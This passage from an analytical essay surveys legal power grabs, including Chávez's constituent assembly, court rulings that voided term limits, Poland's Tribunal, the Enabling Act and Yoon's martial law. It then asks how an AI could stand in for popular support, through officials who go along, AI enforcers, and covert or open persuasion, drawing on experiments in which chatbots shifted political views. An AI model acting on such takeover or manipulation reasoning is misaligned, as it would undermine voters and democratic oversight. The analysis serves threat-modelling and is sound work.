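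The referendum took place on 25 April. Haggard and Kaufman report that 92.4 percent voted for an assembly and 86.5 percent for the rules, while 63 percent of registered voters did not vote. LATINNO's *Referendum for the Convocation of a Constituent National Assembly of 1999*, an entry in a database on political participation in Latin America, gives 87 and 81.7 percent. These figures are lower by about the same proportion on both questions, probably because they count spoiled ballots in the total. By either count, only about a third of registered voters approved the assembly. The opposition parties had not campaigned against it.

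The electoral rules turned this support into almost complete control. Of the assembly's 131 seats, 104 belonged to the states and the capital, 24 to the country as a whole and three to indigenous peoples. Voters chose individual candidates and had as many votes as their state had seats. If 60 percent of voters in an eight-seat state picked the same eight candidates, those candidates would win every seat.

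Chávez toured the country with lists of candidates for his supporters to vote for. Each voter had only ten votes for the 24 national seats, so he proposed twenty candidates and asked supporters in the eastern states to vote for ten of them and supporters in the western states to vote for the other ten. In July his candidates won 65.8 percent of the vote and 94 percent of the seats. Haggard and Kaufman count six opposition seats, while Brewer-Carías, who held one of them, counts five.

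In August the assembly declared that every public body had to obey it. Its members and a crowd of Chávez's supporters occupied the parliament building, and the assembly "deactivated" Congress and began to legislate in its place. The Supreme Court had earlier insisted that the assembly respect the 1961 constitution, but in October it accepted these actions and described the assembly as "supra constitutional". The assembly still replaced nearly all of the Court's judges two months later.

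Voters approved the new constitution in December by 71.8 percent to 28.2 percent. IFES, which tracks elections worldwide, records 3.3 million votes in favor from an electorate of about 11 million. In 2000 Chávez's supporters won 60 percent of the seats in the new single-chamber legislature. He had bypassed Congress with the active support of about three in ten registered voters, but he had also needed a court that gave way and opponents who mostly did not vote.

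Rafael Correa followed the same plan in Ecuador, where his party had run no candidates for Congress. Congress tried to stop his referendum, and the electoral council, under pressure from Correa, dismissed 57 opposition legislators. The Constitutional Court ruled against the dismissals, and the remaining members of Congress then voted to remove all nine of the court's judges. After Ecuadorians elected the new assembly, it dismissed Congress by 110 votes to 18.

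Evo Morales had more trouble in Bolivia. The opposition had regrouped in a new party that was strong in the Senate and the eastern provinces, and it won a rule that the constituent assembly could make decisions only by a two-thirds vote. Morales's supporters tried to evade the rule, but after violent clashes he had to compromise on the constitution and promise not to run again in 2014, a promise he later broke. All three presidents were popular, but Morales got less from his assembly, mainly because his opponents were better organized and held enough seats to bargain with.

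### Judges and term limits

A president at the end of the last permitted term normally needs a constitutional amendment to stay in office, and enough seats to pass it. But in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, a survey of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found that a growing number of courts, chiefly in Latin America, had interpreted term limits away, even though these limits are among the clearest rules in any constitution.

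*The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (Gedan and French, 2025) describes the legal argument that courts used in Nicaragua, Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador. The argument treats running for office as a human right, often one protected by an international treaty, and concludes that a limit on re-election violates the rights of the president or the voters. The courts then put that right above the text of the constitution.

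In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega's party held about two fifths of the legislative seats, and he could not find enough other votes to remove the presidential term limit by amendment. But his pact with a former president had divided the Supreme Court between their two parties. In October 2009 the judges from Ortega's party met without their opponents and ruled that the term limit discriminated against the president and was therefore "inapplicable". Ortega won again in 2011 with a legislative supermajority, which removed the limit from the constitution in 2014. Casas-Zamora reports in *The High-Stakes Threats to Latin American Democracy* that Ortega has since announced that Nicaragua will never hold elections again.

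Honduras's 1982 constitution allowed presidents one term, forbade anyone to amend that rule and removed from office any official who tried. President Manuel Zelaya's opponents cited the last provision to justify the coup that removed him in 2009, after he planned a non-binding vote on a new constitution. In April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court declared all three provisions inapplicable because they restricted free speech and the free choice of voters.

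In *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America*, Landau (2015) calls the ruling bizarre and thinks the judges were probably acting for the governing National Party, which had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five members in 2012. By replacing them, the party got around a term limit that even a unanimous Congress could not lawfully have amended. Its president, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term in 2017.

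Morales's party, by contrast, held two thirds of both chambers in Bolivia, but a constitutional amendment also needed a referendum, and in February 2016 about 51 percent of voters refused to let him run for a fourth term. In November 2017 the constitutional tribunal let him run without their approval, ruling that the term limit violated the American Convention on Human Rights. His legislative majority had helped him get sympathetic judges, since Bolivians elect the tribunal from a list of candidates that two thirds of the legislature must approve.

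A ruling of this kind lets a president run again, but the president still has to win the election or falsify the result. Morales claimed victory in 2019, faced mass protests and accusations of fraud, and resigned after the police mutinied and the head of the army urged him to go. Later judges can also reverse such a ruling, as Bolivia's tribunal did in 2023. That may be why leaders who could amend the constitution did so even after a court had ruled in their favor. In 2021, El Salvador's judges cleared the way for Nayib Bukele to run again. LASA Forum's *Future-Proofing Authoritarianism Through Constitutional Means* describes how, in July 2025, his supermajority took only hours to pass an amendment allowing indefinite re-election.

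Versteeg and colleagues found that presidents who asked a court to interpret term limits away failed only once. This probably reflects when presidents choose that method more than how weak courts are, because a president who expects to lose in court will try something else. In Colombia, Álvaro Uribe was very popular and his allies in Congress had approved a referendum on a third term, but he did not control the Constitutional Court, which stopped the referendum in 2010. The court was hard to pack because three different institutions had proposed the candidates for its nine seats, and Uribe's supporters in Congress were a loose coalition that accepted the ruling. *Courts against backsliding* (Gamboa, García-Holgado and González-Ocantos, 2024) adds cases from Argentina and Mexico in which independent high courts slowed a leader down.

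### Whether the voting rules for amendments matter

*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses a new dataset on how legislatures vote on constitutional amendments to study compliance with term limits in countries that became democracies from the 1970s onward. It compares leaders' compliance under joint voting, in which both chambers vote as one body, and split voting, in which each chamber votes separately.

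After Bolivia's 2005 election, Morales's party had a majority in the lower house but not in the Senate. In a joint vote of both chambers, it would have had 85 of the 157 votes (54 percent), enough for any decision that required a simple majority. If the chambers had voted separately, the Senate could have blocked the same proposal. The larger chamber largely decides the outcome of a joint vote, so a leader who is strong there can outvote a hostile upper house.

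Such rules can constrain only a leader who has to use the amendment procedure, and Honduras's ban on any amendment did not stop its judges. Even for leaders who do try to amend, the supermajority requirement may not be the main obstacle. Versteeg and colleagues found that most failed attempts were due more to popular resistance. A demanding rule may still help by giving opponents more time to organize.

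### Ordinary laws in Poland, 2015 to 2023

Law and Justice won 235 of the 460 seats in Poland's lower house in October 2015. A constitutional amendment would have required 307 votes with all members present. But an ordinary majority of the lower house can elect the fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and the house can regulate the Tribunal's procedures by statute. The party used both powers within weeks.

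The previous government had given it an opening. Shortly before the election, the old parliament had chosen five new judges, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament had met. President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament declared their elections void and chose five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of these the night before the Tribunal was due to rule. The Tribunal held that three of the original five had been properly elected, but Duda still refused to swear them in.

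Parliament then passed a law requiring the Tribunal to hear the most important cases with at least thirteen judges, to rule by a two-thirds majority, and to take cases strictly in the order they arrived. The Tribunal's president would allow only twelve judges to sit. The Tribunal met anyway, in March 2016, and struck the law down. The government refused to publish the ruling, and under the constitution a ruling takes effect only when it is published. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, a judge chosen by Law and Justice took over and allowed the three disputed judges to sit. The party's appointees became a majority during 2017.

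International IDEA's *Parliamentary rules, democratic backsliding and resilient design* observes that changes to procedure attract little public attention and do a government less political damage than open changes to the constitution. The Polish changes drew large demonstrations, but they were technical enough that the government could present them as repairs to a court its opponents had packed first.

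Without a constitutional majority, Law and Justice could not do everything Fidesz had done. The constitution fixed the number of judges at fifteen and their terms at nine years, so the party could not add seats and had to wait for most of the existing judges to leave. It could not protect its policies from a later parliament by writing them into the constitution. It also lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, so when Duda vetoed two of its laws on the judiciary in 2017, it had to negotiate. In 2018 it tried to retire many Supreme Court judges early, including the court's president, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed. After the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop, parliament reinstated the judges.

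Fidesz could change any part of the constitution that blocked its plans. Law and Justice had to ignore parts of it instead. It left rulings unpublished and kept properly elected judges out of their seats, which made its actions much easier to challenge as illegal. The party also needed to keep winning elections. In 2020 the Tribunal banned nearly all abortions, which set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism. Riedl and colleagues think such protests encouraged the opposition parties to form the broad coalition that beat Law and Justice in 2023. But the judges and the president stayed in office, and the new government did not have the votes to remove them.

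### Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933

Because the Enabling Act let Hitler's government depart from the constitution as well as bypass parliament, it had to pass as a constitutional amendment. That required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote in favor. In the election of 5 March 1933, held amid arrests and street violence, the Nazis won 288 of the 647 seats and their nationalist partners won 52. If every member had attended, the government would have needed 432 votes, 92 more than the 340 it had.

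The government reduced that number by keeping opponents away. None of the 81 Communists could attend, because the police had arrested them or were looking for them. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were missing, many of them in custody or in exile. Two members of other parties were absent, which left 538 members. A two-thirds majority of 538 is 359, so the government now needed only 19 more votes.

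But the absences also made it easier for opponents to block the vote by staying away. At least 432 members had to be present, so 216 absences would have blocked it. The Communists and Social Democrats together held 201 seats and would have needed only fifteen others to stay away with them. The government's majority therefore changed the Reichstag's rules to count members who were absent without permission as present. Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the chamber, decided who had permission.

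The remaining votes had to come from other parties. The Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party supplied 91 of them after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the churches. Armed storm troopers stood in and around the hall during the vote. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only the Social Democrats voted against it. If the two Catholic parties had voted no, it would have had 353 votes, six fewer than it needed.

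With the Catholic votes, however, the act would have passed even if all 109 absent members had attended and voted against it, since it received 444 votes and would have needed 432. The arrests mattered mainly as insurance and as a threat. Members of the Centre Party could see what had happened to the Communists, and some feared that refusing would bring worse without stopping Hitler. The government did have popular support, since more than 17 million people had just voted for the Nazis, but it relied on force and fear to get from that support to a two-thirds majority.

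### Peru's unpopular Congress

Unlike the leaders and parties in these countries, Peru's Congress in the early 2020s did not have a large following. The 2021 election split its 130 seats among ten parties, none of which won more than 37. Its approval was below 10 percent in most polls between 2023 and 2025. In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree, but the army and police did not support him, and Congress removed him the same day. About fifty people died in the protests that followed. Many protesters demanded early elections, which Congress refused to hold.

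Its members then weakened several bodies that could check them. They had already chosen most of the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, which went on to limit the power of other courts to review what Congress did. In 2024 Congress removed two members of the board that appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors, and passed a law that made organized crime harder to prosecute, while many legislators were under investigation. Congress also restored a second chamber and allowed legislators to run for re-election. In a 2018 referendum, about nine in ten voters had rejected a second chamber and a large majority had banned re-election.

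Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce (2025) argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* that researchers have focused too much on powerful presidents, and that even fragmented groups in a legislature can concentrate power. In their view, a weak president does not prevent this, because someone else will take the power the president lacks.

Peru's Congress managed for years without popular approval, which is a serious problem for the claim that a legal power grab needs such approval while it is under way. Congress did have the votes in the chamber. Peru's constitution lets Congress amend it without a referendum if more than two thirds of the members agree in two successive sessions, and 91 members voted to add a second chamber in the final vote. No party had won a majority that large, but several parties with little else in common could assemble one when they wanted the same thing.

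The members had been elected and, as with Fidesz after 2010, they kept their seats until the next election even after losing the public's approval. A coalition like this also has limits that a single leader may not have. Its members will support changes that protect them all, but each has reason to stop any other from becoming too strong. In 2025, Congress removed President Dina Boluarte, whom most of its parties had supported until then.

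Guatemala suggests how such an arrangement can fail. Its politicians kept the main opposition candidates out of the 2023 presidential election and then competed among themselves. According to Riedl and colleagues, this allowed the little-known anti-corruption candidate Bernardo Arévalo to win. So an elite coalition can do without popular approval between elections, and perhaps for longer if it controls who may run, but these cases do not show that it can do so indefinitely.

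### An office that the law recognized

In every case someone held an office that gave their actions legal effect. Chávez could call a referendum because he was president, and the electoral authorities had to organize it. If a private citizen had published the same decree, no vote would have been held. Duda could keep judges off the Tribunal because the law required them to take their oath before him. In Honduras, five judges removed a rule that no legislature could lawfully change.

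Not all of these people had won an election. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and politicians chose the judges. But the people who appointed them held office lawfully, and Riedl and colleagues find that elected authorities played a part in all four pathways.

Legal recognition also depended on what other officials would accept. Venezuela's constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly with power over Congress, but the assembly gained that power once the Supreme Court gave way and officials treated its decisions as binding. In Tunisia, judges objected to Saied's actions, but he ignored their rulings and nobody enforced them. An AI with no office would need at least one person who could lawfully sign the decree or issue the ruling, and other officials who would go along with it. In Honduras, five judges were enough to decide the legal question, though the president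 they helped still had to run for re-election.

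## What popular support supplies besides votes

A leader who has signed a decree still needs officials to process it, police and soldiers to enforce it, and the public to put up with it. Popular support makes all of these people more likely to cooperate.

A constituency gives a leader four things. The first is votes, which decide elections and referendums. The second is legal authority, which comes from the seats and offices those votes win and leads courts and ministries to treat the leader's decisions as law. The third is compliance, the readiness of officials, soldiers, judges and citizens to carry out or accept orders. The fourth is freedom from mass resistance, such as general strikes or crowds around parliament, while most people are content or at least resigned.

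Leaders and legislatures have had some of these four things without the others. Peru's Congress had legal authority but little public support, and Bainimarama in Fiji had the army's backing eight years before he won an election. We can therefore judge any substitute for a constituency, including one that an AI might use, by which of the four it provides. A forged election result replaces votes but does not make soldiers fire on a crowd. A machine that did the work of the police would provide compliance, but a court could still rule its orders unlawful.

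### How much voters forgive

Supporters who deserted a leader at the first sign of undemocratic conduct would restrain that leader as much as they helped. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how many Americans would do so. In August and September 2018, 1,691 people in a nationally representative survey each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, party and policies.

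In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, for example by saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. The rival had done something routine, such as serving on the committee that schedules the legislature's sessions. The survey never labeled any position undemocratic, but in an earlier round most respondents had recognized these practices as undemocratic.

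Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average support from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. In contests where the candidates' parties and policies were matched as they usually are in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the undemocratic candidate came from the respondent's own party and the rival from the other, the undemocratic candidate's support fell from 63.1 to 54.8 percent. So only about 13 percent of respondents who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate switched to the rival.

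Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. A voter likes a candidate less the further apart they are on policy. The loss is the square of the distance, multiplied by a weight α for how much the voter cares about policy. An undemocratic candidate loses a further amount δ. Suppose that a candidate at position R, on the right, is undemocratic and a rival at L is not. The voter who is exactly undecided then stands at

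(L + R)/2 + δ/(2α(R − L))

The first term is the midpoint between the candidates, where the undecided voter would stand if both respected democracy. The second term is the penalty, which shrinks as the candidates move apart. Suppose α is 1, δ is 400, and voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With candidates at 40 and 60, the undecided voter moves from 50 to 60, and the undemocratic candidate loses a tenth of the electorate. With candidates at 30 and 70, the undecided voter moves to 55, and the loss is half as large.

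The survey results roughly fit the model. An undemocratic candidate would have lost 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of respondents who saw little difference between the candidates' policies, and 3.0 points in one made up only of those who saw the largest differences. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

Losses of this size can still decide a close election. A candidate who would have won by 52 to 48 loses if 3.5 points go to the rival. But a party that is twenty points ahead would still win easily, and leaders who have rewritten the electoral rules can lose more votes than others and still win.

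Voters may respond differently to real candidates than to invented ones, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives. The Republican candidate, who went on to win, assaulted a journalist the evening before election day, after many people had already voted by mail. Graham and Svolik compared how mail and election-day votes had shifted in each precinct, and found that only politically moderate precincts punished him.

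Later experiments mostly point the same way. Scoggins (2022) pooled studies of this type in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behavior on average, but warned that the average hides an important subset of contests. In a Polish experiment summarized by PoliSciData, voters with a strongly liberal understanding of democracy punished even their own party's candidates, while those who cared less about liberal norms were more forgiving. Other American experiments suggest that people who learn their own party has cheated like the party less afterwards, though few would vote for its opponents. A leader might therefore lose some of the party's supporters' enthusiasm long before losing an election.

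All of this assumes that voters recognize violations of democracy. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that people often avoid choosing between democracy and their preferred policies by changing their idea of what is democratic. They see undemocratic behavior as democratic when a politician promotes a policy they want, and democratic behavior as undemocratic when they dislike the policy. He found this across the political spectrum in 22 democracies, according to DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains*. If he is right, teaching voters to value democracy more would help less than hoped, because many of Orbán's or Chávez's supporters already thought they were defending it.

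Braley and colleagues, in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, present evidence that people accept their own side undermining democracy partly because they fear their opponents will do it first.

Voters forgive leaders mainly because they share a party, a program or an enemy with them. A newcomer with none of these, human or AI, could not count on voters to be as forgiving unless it acted through a party people already supported.

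### Protests against presidents who would not leave

Voters can punish a leader at the polls only every few years, but they can protest at any time. Presidential term limits are a good test of whether this matters, because everyone knows when the president is due to leave. Versteeg and colleagues found in their survey that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. None of those who tried openly ignored the constitution, and most had first come to power through democratic elections.

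About a third of the sixty attempts failed. Fifteen of the failures were attempts to amend the constitution, and the researchers attribute twelve of those fifteen failures to popular resistance. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party refused to support the attempt, and in Colombia the Constitutional Court stopped Uribe. No other court in the survey stopped an attempt on its own. When Niger's court tried in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges and held his referendum anyway. Courts helped the president in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

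Several of these presidents seemed to have the votes they needed. Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, appeared to have a large enough majority in parliament to extend his time in office. But prominent allies left to form their own party, tens of thousands of people demonstrated, and in October 2014 protesters burned the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign.

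In Malawi in 2002, President Bakili Muluzi used bribes and a party militia to win over or frighten members of parliament, and his term-limit amendment fell three votes short of two thirds. Eight members of his own party had campaigned against it. Students, churches and foreign donors had also begun to organize against it, and some leading businessmen later joined them. Muluzi's second proposal, which asked for just one more term, never reached a vote.

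These numbers do not establish that protest caused these attempts to fail. To measure its effect, we would also need to know how often presidents succeeded despite protests, as Paul Biya did in Cameroon in 2008. Opposition members walked out of parliament and riots broke out, partly over his plan to abolish term limits. Dozens of people died when he used force, and he still got his amendment. An unpopular president is also more likely to face protests and to lose allies, so the protests may partly be a sign of weakness that would have made the attempt fail anyway. And the researchers identified the causes of failure from news reports and other published accounts, which would probably cover a burning parliament but might miss a quiet refusal by a few party bosses.

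However, the count leaves out presidents who never attempted a power grab because they expected an uprising, so it may understate the effect of resistance. Presidents can also misjudge their own popularity when they control the media and citizens are afraid to criticize them. People who hide their opinions from pollsters may express them once a small protest makes speaking out look safe.

Paraguay provides the clearest evidence that protest can matter in itself. President Horacio Cartes's party had solid majorities in both chambers in 2017, and the followers of two former presidents, who also wanted to run again, supported the amendment, which the Senate had already passed. About 3,000 people then protested in the capital, some set fire to part of the Congress building, and the Catholic Church opposed the plan. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop that he was giving up. Three thousand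 people are a tiny share of Paraguay's population, so their numbers alone can't explain his retreat. He probably took the Church's opposition as a sign that many more people agreed with the protesters.

### South Korea in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. His party held 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and only about one in five South Koreans approved of his work. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, but it also allows a majority of all Assembly members, or 151, to demand its end.

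The martial law command banned political activity, including the Assembly's. Soldiers and police surrounded the building, and special forces broke windows to get in while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal martial law. The vote was 190 to 0 at about one in the morning, and 18 of those lawmakers belonged to Yoon's party. The cabinet lifted martial law a few hours later.

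Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, later testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to have the lawmakers dragged out. His troops never did so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose unit guarded the capital, testified that his superior gave him a similar order and that he told units still on their way to wait before crossing the bridge to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick repeal of martial law to the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

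Soldiers obeyed the unpopular president's orders to board the helicopters, and police closed the gates. Compliance failed only at the last step, when officers would have had to use force against elected politicians in front of cameras and a crowd. That failure was enough because the lawmakers needed only a couple of hours and 151 votes. Replacing hesitant officers with AI systems would therefore make a large difference if those systems carried out the last step as readily as the first.

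An officer ordered to help with a power grab has to guess who will be in charge afterward. Obeying looks safe if most people support the president, but could lead to prison if the president is weak. Popular support can therefore lead even soldiers who dislike the president to comply. Compliance also depends on whether the order looks legal, because a court may later punish those who carry out an illegal one.

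The later verdicts show that risk. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest.

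Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) covers a third case, in which judges found that Yoon had sent drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. The court also sentenced his former defense minister to 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence to ten.

### Crises, windfalls and El Salvador

Yoon tried to overcome the legislature with very little support. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that even popular leaders usually fail to overcome democratic institutions. In *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), he examined forty populist governments in Latin America and Europe and found that only seven destroyed democracy. In his account, this happened only where institutions were weak or easy to change and the leader also had an unusual opportunity to win overwhelming support, either a severe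 crisis that the leader could resolve or a huge windfall from oil and gas.

Fujimori ended hyperinflation in Peru and weakened a violent insurgency, while Chávez had an oil boom to spend. Most other populists had neither a crisis they could resolve nor a windfall, and legislatures, courts or voters stopped them. It is hard to tell in advance which crises a leader can resolve, which weakens the argument. With only seven positive cases, it is also easy to find conditions that fit all of them. But the argument does explain why so many leaders with similar ambitions failed.

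The strongest recent case is El Salvador, where an election gave Nayib Bukele the control over the legislature that he had failed to get with soldiers. Bukele won the presidency in 2019 with 53 percent of the vote, but his allies held about one in eight seats in the legislature. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to demand approval of a security loan. Most lawmakers stayed away, the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber ordered him not to use the army this way, and he backed down. A year later his party won 56 of the 84 seats. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber.

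After gangs killed 87 people in one weekend in March 2022, El Salvador's legislature suspended several constitutional rights, and the police and army arrested more than 80,000 people over the next few years. The official murder rate fell from about 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to about 2 in 2024. Bukele won re-election that year with roughly 85 percent of the vote, although the constitution had long barred consecutive terms.

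Murders had been falling since 2015, and the United States accused his government of secretly bargaining with the gangs, so he may deserve less credit for the decline than he received. Some Salvadorans may also hesitate to criticize him to a pollster. Even so, a victory on that scale is hard to explain without real gratitude for safer streets.

### Why Fidesz lost its voters

Gratitude of this kind can fade. Fidesz won its two-thirds majority in 2010 after a financial crisis had discredited the Socialists, and Hungary's economy was growing quickly before the elections of 2018 and 2022. Then inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023, and the economy barely grew for three years. The European Union was also withholding money over corruption and the rule of law. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, puts the frozen funds at €16.4 billion. In 2024 Hungary's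 president resigned after pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse, and Péter Magyar broke with Fidesz during the scandal.

Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, give less weight to the economy. They point out that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that Fidesz had managed to blame others for them in three earlier elections. They argue that this time Orbán no longer looked inevitable. By June 2025, a survey found that Hungarians thought Magyar would make a more competent prime minister than Orbán.

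Fidesz told voters that Magyar would drag the country into war, but the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Magyar warned supporters about smears in advance, so people recognized them when they came. Fidesz's leaders had come to believe their own media, which made it harder for them to notice that they were losing.

Demeny and Krekó probably understate how much the economy had worsened since the previous election. But their account fits fairly well with the economic one, because a government finds it harder to explain away the prices people pay every day once a credible rival offers another explanation. *Breaking the Spell* also credits more than 2,500 local groups that campaigned for Tisza, but it comes from activists who have an interest in showing that organizing works.

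### Whether support matters less after capture

Leaders who control the media, the courts and the electoral rules can still lose elections. In Hungary, the electoral rules had enlarged Fidesz's majorities but did not prevent its defeat in 2026. Law and Justice in Poland lost in 2023 although it had captured the constitutional court and public television. Many observers had expected otherwise, reasoning that such leaders need little genuine support because the media can hide failures, the courts can disqualify rivals and the rules can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats.

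Venezuela is better evidence for the pessimists. After the presidential election of July 2024, opposition volunteers published tally sheets from more than four fifths of the voting machines, which showed their candidate with about 67 percent of the vote and President Nicolás Maduro with about 30. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, the Supreme Court confirmed it, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people as protests spread. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and stayed in power until American forces captured him a year later.

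Maduro was able to replace votes with false results only because the council, the judges and the army went along. He could also draw on institutions that Chávez, while he was popular, had filled with loyalists. Senior officers held ministries and ran state companies, so they had much to lose if the government fell. More than three million people still voted for Maduro when he lost, but by then he depended much more on the army and the officials who counted the votes.

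## Creating a majority through AI persuasion

An AI starts without the army officers and election officials who kept Nicolás Maduro in power, but it can try to persuade people. Persuasion is the only substitute for a following that could provide everything a real following does. If enough people came to share the AI's goals, they would vote for its allies, carry out those allies' orders and see no reason to protest, and nobody would have to break the law.

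### The claim that a superintelligence could win any vote

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, could defeat any opposition by force, including the army. Democracy would then survive only if the controller allowed it to. A reader's comment below the essay focuses instead on persuasion, claiming that an ASI would find it "easy to manipulate public opinion" to get any political outcome it wanted, without breaking any laws. The commenter concludes that democracy would then have almost no importance.

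The comment offers no evidence, and other readers disputed it. One replied that there might be many superintelligences, which could police one another's attempts at manipulation. The same reader thought it might be easier to lead the public toward goals people would approve of on reflection than toward random ones. If so, a misaligned AI would find it harder to persuade the public than a benevolent one would, because people would be less likely to approve of its goals on reflection.

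Researchers have measured how well current AI systems change political opinions. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, but these results allow a rough estimate of how many votes an AI could gain through persuasion.

### What the experiments found

Two studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can change political views. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited voters for the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, including about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

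The chatbots moved Americans less than Canadians or Poles. According to a news report republished by the website Brewminate, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward her, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so chatbots may not have the same effect in a real campaign.

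The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested AI persuasion on British policies instead of candidates, with about 77,000 participants. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 percent more than a single message written by the model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

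None of this showed whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

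The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points beyond that. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

AI seems to have beaten the debaters because it wrote so much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The more factual claims a conversation contained, the further opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

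Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers increased it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a Forethought newsletter, Linch (2026) doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound are a good guide to larger ones.

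The people in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation and been paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that people used for other things. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second and third groups had an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

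One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is equivalent to 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 for the covert argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

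That seems right for chatbots as people use them now, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, so it may have had few chances. The open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect presumably had little time to fade. A chatbot that often brought up politics itself might have an effect larger than 1 point, although its users would also be more likely to notice.

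### Why an experimental effect is not an election result

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Researchers guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to take part in experiments, but campaigns have to reach voters on their own.

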